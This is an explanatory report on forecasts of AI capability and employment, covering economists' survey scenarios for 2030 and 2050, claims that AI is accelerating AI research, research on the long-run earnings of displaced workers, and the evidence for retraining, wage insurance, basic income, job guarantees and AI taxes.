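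Karger and colleagues asked about capability and employment separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of invited experts completed it. Just two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, that the researchers had hoped to include.

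### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents chose among three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone was using AI for it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than every human freelancer |
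| Research | Literature reviews like a good PhD student's | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The other groups gave broadly similar answers, and all of them thought the rapid scenario was the least likely. The economists then forecast the US economy, first based on their overall expectations and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

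| Economists' median forecast | 2025 | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | – | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |

In the rapid scenario, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in the economists' central forecast. But growth of 3.5% a year was ordinary in the 1950s and 1960s, and no group's median forecast came close to the 30% a year that some growth models predict.

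AI accounts for only part of the fall in participation. Even in the slow scenario, the economists expect participation to be 59.2% in 2050, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute about four percentage points of the rapid scenario's fall to AI, or roughly ten million jobs. The economists are also very unsure. In their pooled forecasts for the rapid scenario, there is about a one-in-seven chance that participation will be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

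Most official projections show less change. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecast of 2.5% growth for 2025–29 with nine forecasts from governments, banks and others. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%. The Congressional Budget Office expects labour force participation of about 62% in the late 2040s. That is well above what the economists expect even with slow AI progress, so most of the gap between the two forecasts has little to do with AI.

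Estimates of AI's own contribution also vary. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The OECD estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries over ten years, which compounds to a total gain of 4% to 14%.

### How close are agents to these scenarios?

In software, agents already seem to have passed the slow scenario. Their 50% time horizon is about a working week, so they should succeed on roughly 80% of METR's eight-hour tasks, though those tasks are tidier than client work.

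The moderate scenario requires much more than reaching that horizon, at which an agent can still fail half the time and cost more than a person. If "almost all" means 95%, METR's logistic curve implies that the 50% horizon would have to reach about 1,300 hours, which is five more doublings. That would take until mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and until late 2029 if it returns to the older pace of seven months. Agents would probably take longer to reach that level on real freelance jobs, because the instructions are vaguer. Even so, the economists' combined 61% probability of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 now looks low for software.

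It may be about right for robots, which makes the survey hard to use for forecasting digital labour. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect white-collar jobs to stay at about a fifth of the labour force until 2050, while blue-collar jobs fall from 13% to 8%. Those numbers make sense only if robots are good enough to take over factory work. AI experts and superforecasters expect white-collar jobs to shrink to 18% and 16% respectively. None of the three scenarios combines excellent agents with mediocre robots, although that seems at least as likely as rapid progress in both. Respondents who departed from the scenarios' wording mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

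The survey also closed before most of 2026's progress. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

That panel's answers fit the survey's most surprising result. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly share the same economics and differ over how fast AI will improve. In Cunningham's words, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which measures how widely they spread:

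total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then divided each part into individual forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters.

| Source of variance among economists | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
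| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement among forecasters. They disagree mainly about the economic effects of a given level of AI, and hardly at all about AI progress.

The raw forecasts show why. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it less than 7%. But they expected growth in 2030 to be only about 0.7 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with moderate progress, so shifting 13 percentage points of probability from the moderate scenario to the rapid one raises a growth forecast by about 0.1 point. Within the moderate scenario, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.2% to 3.0%.

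The method understates disagreement about AI. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so when one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the resulting difference in their forecasts is counted as disagreement about the economy rather than about AI. Judging by the median forecasts, this could explain a gap of about a quarter of a percentage point in growth forecasts, which isn't enough to reverse the result.

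Cunningham could still be right about people outside the sample. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme expectations at AI companies, where some people expect systems far beyond the rapid scenario. But the groups also disagree about AI's economic effects. Even given the same rapid scenario, AI experts forecast growth of 5.3% in 2050, while economists forecast 3.5%.

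### Why some forecasters now expect 2027

The most aggressive forecasts come from people who think AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They considered that the most likely single year, although their median dates were somewhat later. Their group, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

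Their main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up in the next year. In a separate review, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

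If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues had published a model less than three months earlier, and even its most aggressive version put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They then estimated the new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
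| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it seems, because they share much of their evidence. When METR included models from other developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If 1.4 is right and AI again explains 80% of the increase, AI has sped up progress by only about 1.3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that is at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's released models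 could represent one sudden jump with no lasting acceleration. The case for acceleration depends on unreleased models and on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be to double the overall pace of progress in capabilities. That pace depends on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If that computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the gain in labour is the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Since ideas get harder to find as research speeds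 up, Cotra guesses that the figure today is about 10 times, compared with the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Thomas Kwa's estimate for the spring, based on Anthropic's code output, was only 2.5 times. Working backwards from 2.5 with Cotra's calculation gives overall progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, close to METR's lower figure. AI may have improved a lot between spring and October. But two METR researchers, using different public evidence, have reached such different numbers that the published data don't provide enough support for a forecast of 2027.

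The forecast also depends on AI's judgement, because a superhuman researcher has to choose good research directions. Newsroom America cites this as an example of work that is hard to train for, because success takes so long to confirm. In their first method, Lifland and colleagues assume that this judgement will keep improving at its recent rate.

### Can a long project be split into short tasks?

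Agents may be able to do months of work without a time horizon of months. Cotra argues that longer work is easier to divide. Ten people could not usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A simple browser game takes a day to write and is also hard to divide, since the graphics, controls and rules affect each other. In a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the stock system. Work that takes years nearly always breaks into smaller milestones.

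If this held completely, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that it does. People on a project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that isn't written down in tickets, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could complete without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap enough, and can keep at tedious work long enough, to write far more documentation than human teams do.

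Reliability matters at least as much. Suppose a project consists of 20 week-long pieces, and an agent has an independent 50% chance of completing each one. It would finish the whole project about once in a million attempts. With a 95% chance per piece, it would finish 36% of the time, and with a 99% chance, 82% of the time. A planning agent can improve these odds by spotting failures and reassigning those pieces, but only if it can recognise bad work and some agent is able to do the piece. Splitting up a project should therefore work much sooner for software with good automatic tests than for a legal dispute or a marketing campaign.

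### From capability to unemployment

Lifland and colleagues forecast what AI will be able to do. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

For unemployment to reach even 10% by the end of 2030, from 4.0% today, roughly ten million more people would have to be out of work, or about 200,000 more a month. Goldman Sachs put AI's net effect in June 2026 at 11,000 jobs lost a month, so the losses would have to grow nearly twentyfold and stay at that level. That could happen if firms replace whole teams at once, or if a recession makes them act on plans they have postponed. Unemployment of 10% by 2030 is far outside what most of the survey's respondents expect. The economists forecast 6% in 2030 even with rapid progress, and the AI experts forecast 8% for 2050.

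Unemployment may also be the wrong measure, since it leaves out people who stop looking for work. In the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, labour force participation falls much more than unemployment rises.

The economists expect adoption to be slow, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, which partly explains the gap between capability and employment. They forecast that generative AI will assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.4% in 2024, or with 24% if progress is rapid. In December 2025, American employees reported using it for the equivalent of about 4.5% of a 40-hour week. These figures come from different surveys, but adoption so far looks close to the economists' central forecast.

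### How earlier forecasts have done

Capability forecasts have missed in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March that looked too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours. Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. In November the reported figure was about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then and estimated how long most of them take people, but the January forecast was probably too low and the March one too high.

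Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Cotra expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30 billion. Part of the revenue error may come from a starting figure that was too low.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project also graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. Yet in November the group estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the same scenario. Both results can be true because the first compares many published measures, while the second relies on METR's estimate for one company.

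The group's dates have moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change in August. Before METR's assessment, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Since one heavily redacted report can move a forecast by a year or more, the forecast could move back just as quickly.

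Few predictions about jobs have been specific enough to score. Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists was wrong about demand for them. *AI 2027* did better when it forecast turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers in late 2026. Employment of young developers has fallen substantially, though economists still can't say how much of the fall AI caused. Amodei's prediction and the economists' first forecasts can't be scored until about 2030.

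## What happens to displaced workers, and which policies would help?

Economists have measured how much people lost in earnings after earlier waves of layoffs, though they can't say how many people AI will displace. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25% of their annual earnings over the long term. Most later studies found persistent losses of 15% to 25%, according to *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025).

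Most of displaced workers' lost earnings come from lower pay in the next job. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) studied people displaced in Washington State during the Great Recession. Their hourly pay dropped when they lost their jobs and recovered slowly. Losing an employer that paid better than others explained only 17% of the loss. Much of the rest probably comes from losing a job that suited them unusually well. For example, a claims handler who knows one insurer's systems and brokers is worth less to another insurer.

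Displaced workers lose much more when the economy is weak. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found that men displaced in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8%. Someone earning $80,000 a year would lose $112,000 in the first case and $224,000 in the second.

Losses vary enormously around these averages. When Hanushek and colleagues followed workers from West German firms that closed between 2000 and 2005, the most common loss was about three months' pay over five years, and roughly a quarter of workers ended up better off. A minority with catastrophic losses raised the average loss. Even people of similar age and education who had done the same job at the same firm fared very differently, so governments can't easily predict who will need help.

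Losing a job to technology has been somewhat worse than losing one for other reasons. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs study of more than 20,000 Americans. Over ten years, the earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Workers displaced by technology tended to move into more routine jobs, because the technology had also reduced the value of their skills.

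### Places recover sooner than people

Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced automatic switching in more than half of the American telephone network, replacing the operators who had connected calls by hand. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the number of young women working as operators in a city immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Yet women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have jobs, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more waitresses.

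The existing operators did worse. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working a decade later than operators in cities that kept manual switching. Those who did work were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Younger women's recovery depended on the wider economy. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, their employment fell after the switch.

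Workers displaced by AI may fare worse than this precedent suggests, because agents may also be able to do the jobs that replace the old ones, whereas the switching equipment could only connect calls.

American towns that competed with Chinese imports after 2000 recovered in a similar way. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) attributes the loss of 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to this competition. By 2013 the affected places had gained enough other jobs to replace those lost. But the new jobs were mostly in lower-paying services such as shops, clinics and restaurants, and went largely to immigrants and to young people who had still been at school when the losses began.

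Few of the original factory workers moved into these jobs. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their earnings grew more slowly and they became less likely to move elsewhere. By 2019, the best-paid third had nearly caught up with similar workers in other places, while many in the lowest-paid third had lost their jobs. National employment figures can therefore look good even when many of the people who lost work never recover.

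### Which exposed workers could adapt?

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. The score combines four factors with equal weight:

- Savings let people keep looking instead of taking the first offer. They don't clearly lead to higher pay, but they do seem to help people find permanent work.
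- Older workers retrain and relocate less. In one American study, displaced people aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.
- Dense labour markets offer more alternatives nearby.
- Transferable skills make it easier to change occupation without a large pay cut.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of employment most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average scores for capacity to adapt to job loss. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in the lowest-scoring quarter. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of these 6.1 million workers are women. In the table, a score of 14 means that an occupation's workers are better placed to adapt than 14% of American workers.

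| Highly exposed occupation | Workers | Adaptability score |
|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 1.7 million | 14 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 22 |
| Interpreters and translators | 53,000 | 29 |
| Web developers | 79,000 | 97 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 341,000 | 99 |

The high scores may overstate how adaptable these workers are. The index counts a skill as transferable if other occupations use it, even if AI can do those jobs too. A web developer who could become a software tester looks adaptable, but the same agent might automate both jobs. The savings measure also subtracts credit card debt but leaves out mortgage payments. The evidence on education is mixed. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study in which displaced graduates' wages fell by 20%, compared with 3% for people who hadn't finished high school, and a Swedish study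 in which educated workers lost less.

In Goldman's data on workers displaced by technology in the past, younger, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much as others. But the payroll data on AI mainly show firms hiring fewer young people, and studies of displaced workers leave out people who never got a first job. People who graduate during recessions are a closer comparison, and their earnings can suffer for years.

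### Why speed matters

A slow transition lets people retire or change jobs a few at a time, and lets students choose other careers. Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market* predicts that if AI displaces 6–7% of workers over a decade, unemployment will rise by only 0.6 percentage points, but that the effects will be much larger if the losses come early.

By mid-2026 Goldman had raised its estimate to about 15 million displaced workers over ten years, according to the Miami Herald. The American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, so creating 5% more would absorb the 1.5 million workers displaced in an average year. If all 15 million lost their jobs within two years, job creation would have to rise by 25%, probably while firms were cutting back.

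The number of displaced workers who are unemployed at any time is roughly the number displaced each year multiplied by the years each takes to find a job. If everyone takes a year, 15 million job losses spread over ten years would add about 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate, and the same losses over two years would add about 4.4. The second figure is probably too low, because people take longer to find work when millions of others are looking.

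### How a shock to office workers would differ

Office workers have more savings than factory workers and live in more varied places, but they also have larger financial commitments. Someone who earned $150,000 a year and has a $3,500 monthly mortgage payment can't cover it with unemployment benefit of, say, $600 a week (about $2,600 a month). They may have to sell the house, perhaps when many of their neighbours are selling too.

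Professionals' spending also supports other people's jobs. Estimates of the best-paid fifth's share of American consumer spending range from 47% to 65%. Citrini Research, which writes for investors, described a fictional crisis in which displaced professionals spend less, firms respond by buying more AI, and defaults spread through a $13 trillion mortgage market. Its claim that this spiral has "no natural brake" seems exaggerated, because lower prices, interest rate cuts and government benefits would all support spending. But lenders approved these mortgages on the assumption that professional salaries would last.

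The government would lose tax revenue just as it needed to spend more. Under 2025 rules, a single person earning $150,000 pays about $25,000 in federal income tax, and payroll taxes bring in another $23,000. If an employer replaces that person with agents costing $50,000 a year and keeps the savings as profit, the 21% corporate tax on the extra profit brings in about $23,000, less than half of what the government used to collect. If competition forces the firm to lower its prices instead, the government collects even less from it.

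Displaced office workers would also compete with each other. Analysts who lose their jobs when one insurer closes can apply to other insurers, but if every insurer adopts the same agent in the same year, analysts across the industry would all need a different kind of job at once. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerical workers moving into childcare, which has little exposure to AI but could become crowded.

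### What economists and the public support

Karger and colleagues asked their survey respondents for economic forecasts and also about specific policies. The table lists the five policies that would support workers or tax AI, with the economists' median forecasts for 2030.

| Policy and funding | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on labour force participation | Effect on annual GDP growth |
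|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years, from a payroll tax | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 points (+1 with rapid AI progress) | +0.1 points (+0.2 with rapid AI progress) |
| Unemployment insurance: 75% of salary for up to 18 months plus wage insurance, from employers' payroll taxes | 62.3% | 64.0% | None | None |
| Basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult, from a 15% VAT | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 points | None |
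| Compute tax: $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy AI users, paid out to consumers | 30.5% | 55.2% | None | None |
| Job guarantee: at least $15 an hour with benefits, from a 0.5% VAT | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 to +2 points | None |

The economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation the most but liked it the least, so they care about more than these two outcomes. Karger and colleagues didn't specify a scenario when they asked about support, so the 71.8% support for retraining doesn't show that economists would rely on it if millions of people lost their jobs at once. Several wrote that automation might overwhelm retraining programmes.

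### Retraining

Retraining is meant to replace skills that have lost their value. The main American evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that combined training with longer unemployment benefits for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) estimates the programme's effect using the fact that some government investigators approved applications more readily than others. Over ten years, workers who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who didn't, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more each year.

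Goldman found a smaller benefit. Displaced workers who took vocational or technical courses within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade. They chose to enrol, though, so they may have been more determined to begin with.

In the survey's version, a full two years of training would cost up to $50,000 a person, or $50 billion for a million people. The main objection is that somebody has to predict which skills will still be valuable when the course ends. If agents' time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold during a two-year course. Training for work that requires a physical presence or a licence is safer than training for another office job, but only while there are enough such jobs.

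### Unemployment and wage insurance

Unemployment insurance helps people pay their bills and gives them time to find a suitable job. The second effect seems to be small. Manning and Aguirre cite an Austrian study in which nine extra weeks of benefits raised pay in the next job by 0.5%, and a German one in which longer benefits lowered it. The main argument for generous benefits is therefore that they prevent hardship. At 75% of salary for 18 months, someone who earned $100,000 a year could receive $112,500, so paying a million such people would cost about $110 billion. The usual objection is that some recipients would delay returning to work.

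Wage insurance pays people only once they are working again. If someone goes from a $52,000 job to one that pays $42,000, insurance that covers half of the difference pays $5,000 a year. This makes people more willing to accept a lower-paid job, and they search harder because any job is worth more to them.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied the wage insurance that Trade Adjustment Assistance offered to people aged 50 or over, which paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. They compared the outcomes of workers who were just over and just under 50 when they lost their jobs. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so they subtracted the difference in outcomes between the same age groups among workers whose applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance the government had turned down.

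Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed during the first two years, but this advantage had faded by the fourth. Excluding the subsidy, they earned over $18,000 more over four years than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. The programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

The younger group could still get retraining, so wage insurance was better for 50-year-olds than training alone, at least for four years. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that insurance and training may have similar long-run effects in Virginia, so the advantage may not last. Wage insurance also didn't make people more likely to change industry or move to another area, although its supporters had hoped it would.

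This is some of the best evidence for any of these policies, but it may not carry over to AI. Most of the benefit came from people finding a job about three months sooner. In a small programme, this needn't hurt anyone else, but if millions of people apply for the same vacancies, one person's quick return to work can keep another unemployed. The American programme also capped payments at $10,000 and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, so it would have done little for most professionals. The rules of a Canadian trial, which required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, partly explain its modest results.

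### Basic income

A basic income gives everyone the same payment, so nobody has to prove that AI took their job. In an American trial led by Eva Vivalt and Elizabeth Rhodes, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two hours a week less than a control group that received $50 a month. In a German trial, 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years and worked about as much as a control group.

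These trials are a reasonable guide to how much extra money reduces work when jobs are available. They can't show what happens when everyone receives the payment and also pays the tax that funds it. If AI leaves too few jobs, it matters less that some people choose to work less, so the main economic objection to basic income is weaker in the situation its supporters worry about.

Cost is a more serious problem. Paying about 267 million American adults $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion, over a tenth of GDP. In the survey, a 0.7% VAT was supposed to raise about $120 billion. Proportionally, a 15% VAT would raise about $2.6 trillion, which is $600 billion too little. The payment is also poorly matched to a sudden loss of office jobs. It would replace only 12% of a $100,000 salary, and most of the money would go to people who still have jobs.

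### Job guarantees

Under a job guarantee, the government employs anyone who wants work. This replaces the pay, routine and company that people lose with a job. In the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, a programme that began in 2020 offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that it sharply reduced long-term unemployment and improved participants' incomes and social lives.

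A scheme for one small town can give each person individual attention, but a national one would have to find useful work for millions of people within months, and could take staff from private employers who pay little more than $15 an hour. The 0.5% VAT in the survey also looks inadequate. By the same arithmetic as before, it would raise about $86 billion, enough to pay 2.7 million people full-time at $15 an hour before the cost of any benefits, equipment or supervisors. A 1-point rise in participation alone would add 2.76 million people to the labour force, on top of those already unemployed.

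### Taxes on capital and AI

Taxes on capital or AI could pay for these policies and discourage automation that saves a firm little money. Abbott and Bogenschneider, cited by Karger and colleagues, argue that tax systems favour machines because they tax wages but let firms deduct the cost of automation. An employer may therefore replace a worker with an agent that is no cheaper before tax. Taxing workers and machines more equally would reduce that incentive. It would also protect public revenue if income shifts from wages to profits, though companies and investors can move to countries with lower taxes.

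A tax on computing alone would raise little. The surveyed economists expect AI to use 4% of US electricity in 2030, or roughly 170 million megawatt-hours. A tax of $50 per megawatt-hour would therefore raise at most $8.5 billion, about $32 per adult. It wouldn't slow automation much either, since it would add only 3.5 cents an hour to the cost of running a 700-watt chip. A tax on AI companies' revenue could raise more. Altiorem's *Modeling ghost GDP* describes a 3% tax that would raise $90 billion, but that assumes $3 trillion of AI revenue.

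### Slow change or a fast shock?

If AI displaces people gradually, retraining and wage insurance look like the best choices. Other employers would still be hiring, colleges would have time to adjust their courses, and the evidence on these policies comes from economies in similar conditions. Wage insurance also has the advantage of paying according to what each person actually loses, which nobody can predict well.

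Both work badly when there are few jobs to go to. In a fast, broad shock, cash has to come first, because people can lose their homes before a training course ends. More generous unemployment insurance suits displaced professionals better than a basic income does, because it replaces a share of their former pay. But it runs out, and it excludes graduates who have never worked. A basic income or job guarantee makes more sense if the shortage of work lasts, and by then taxes on capital would probably have to replace some of the lost taxes on wages.

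A government can prepare without knowing which of these will happen by passing a law that automatically lengthens unemployment benefits when unemployment reaches a certain level, as the United States already does state by state. That would have been useful in 2020, when Congress quickly approved an extra $600 a week for the unemployed but outdated state computer systems delayed payments to many people.

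### What governments have done

In the survey, economists thought none of the policies was likely to become US law by the end of 2026. They gave retraining a 10% chance, and basic income and the job guarantee less than 1% each.

American measures have so far focused on training workers and collecting data on layoffs. A law passed in July 2025 extended federal student grants, from July 2026, to job-training courses as short as eight weeks. The White House's AI Action Plan, also published in July 2025, called for rapid retraining of workers displaced by AI. In 2025 New York State began asking employers whether automation was a reason for mass layoffs. That November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report job losses caused by AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the source of most of the evidence on retraining and wage insurance, stopped accepting new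 groups of workers in July 2022 when its authorisation lapsed.

Singapore combines training with income support. It gives citizens aged 40 and over S$4,000 to spend on courses, and since April 2025 it has paid lower- and middle-income people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months.

Proposals to tax automation have made less progress. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. Three months earlier, Congress had moved in the other direction by letting companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year they buy it.
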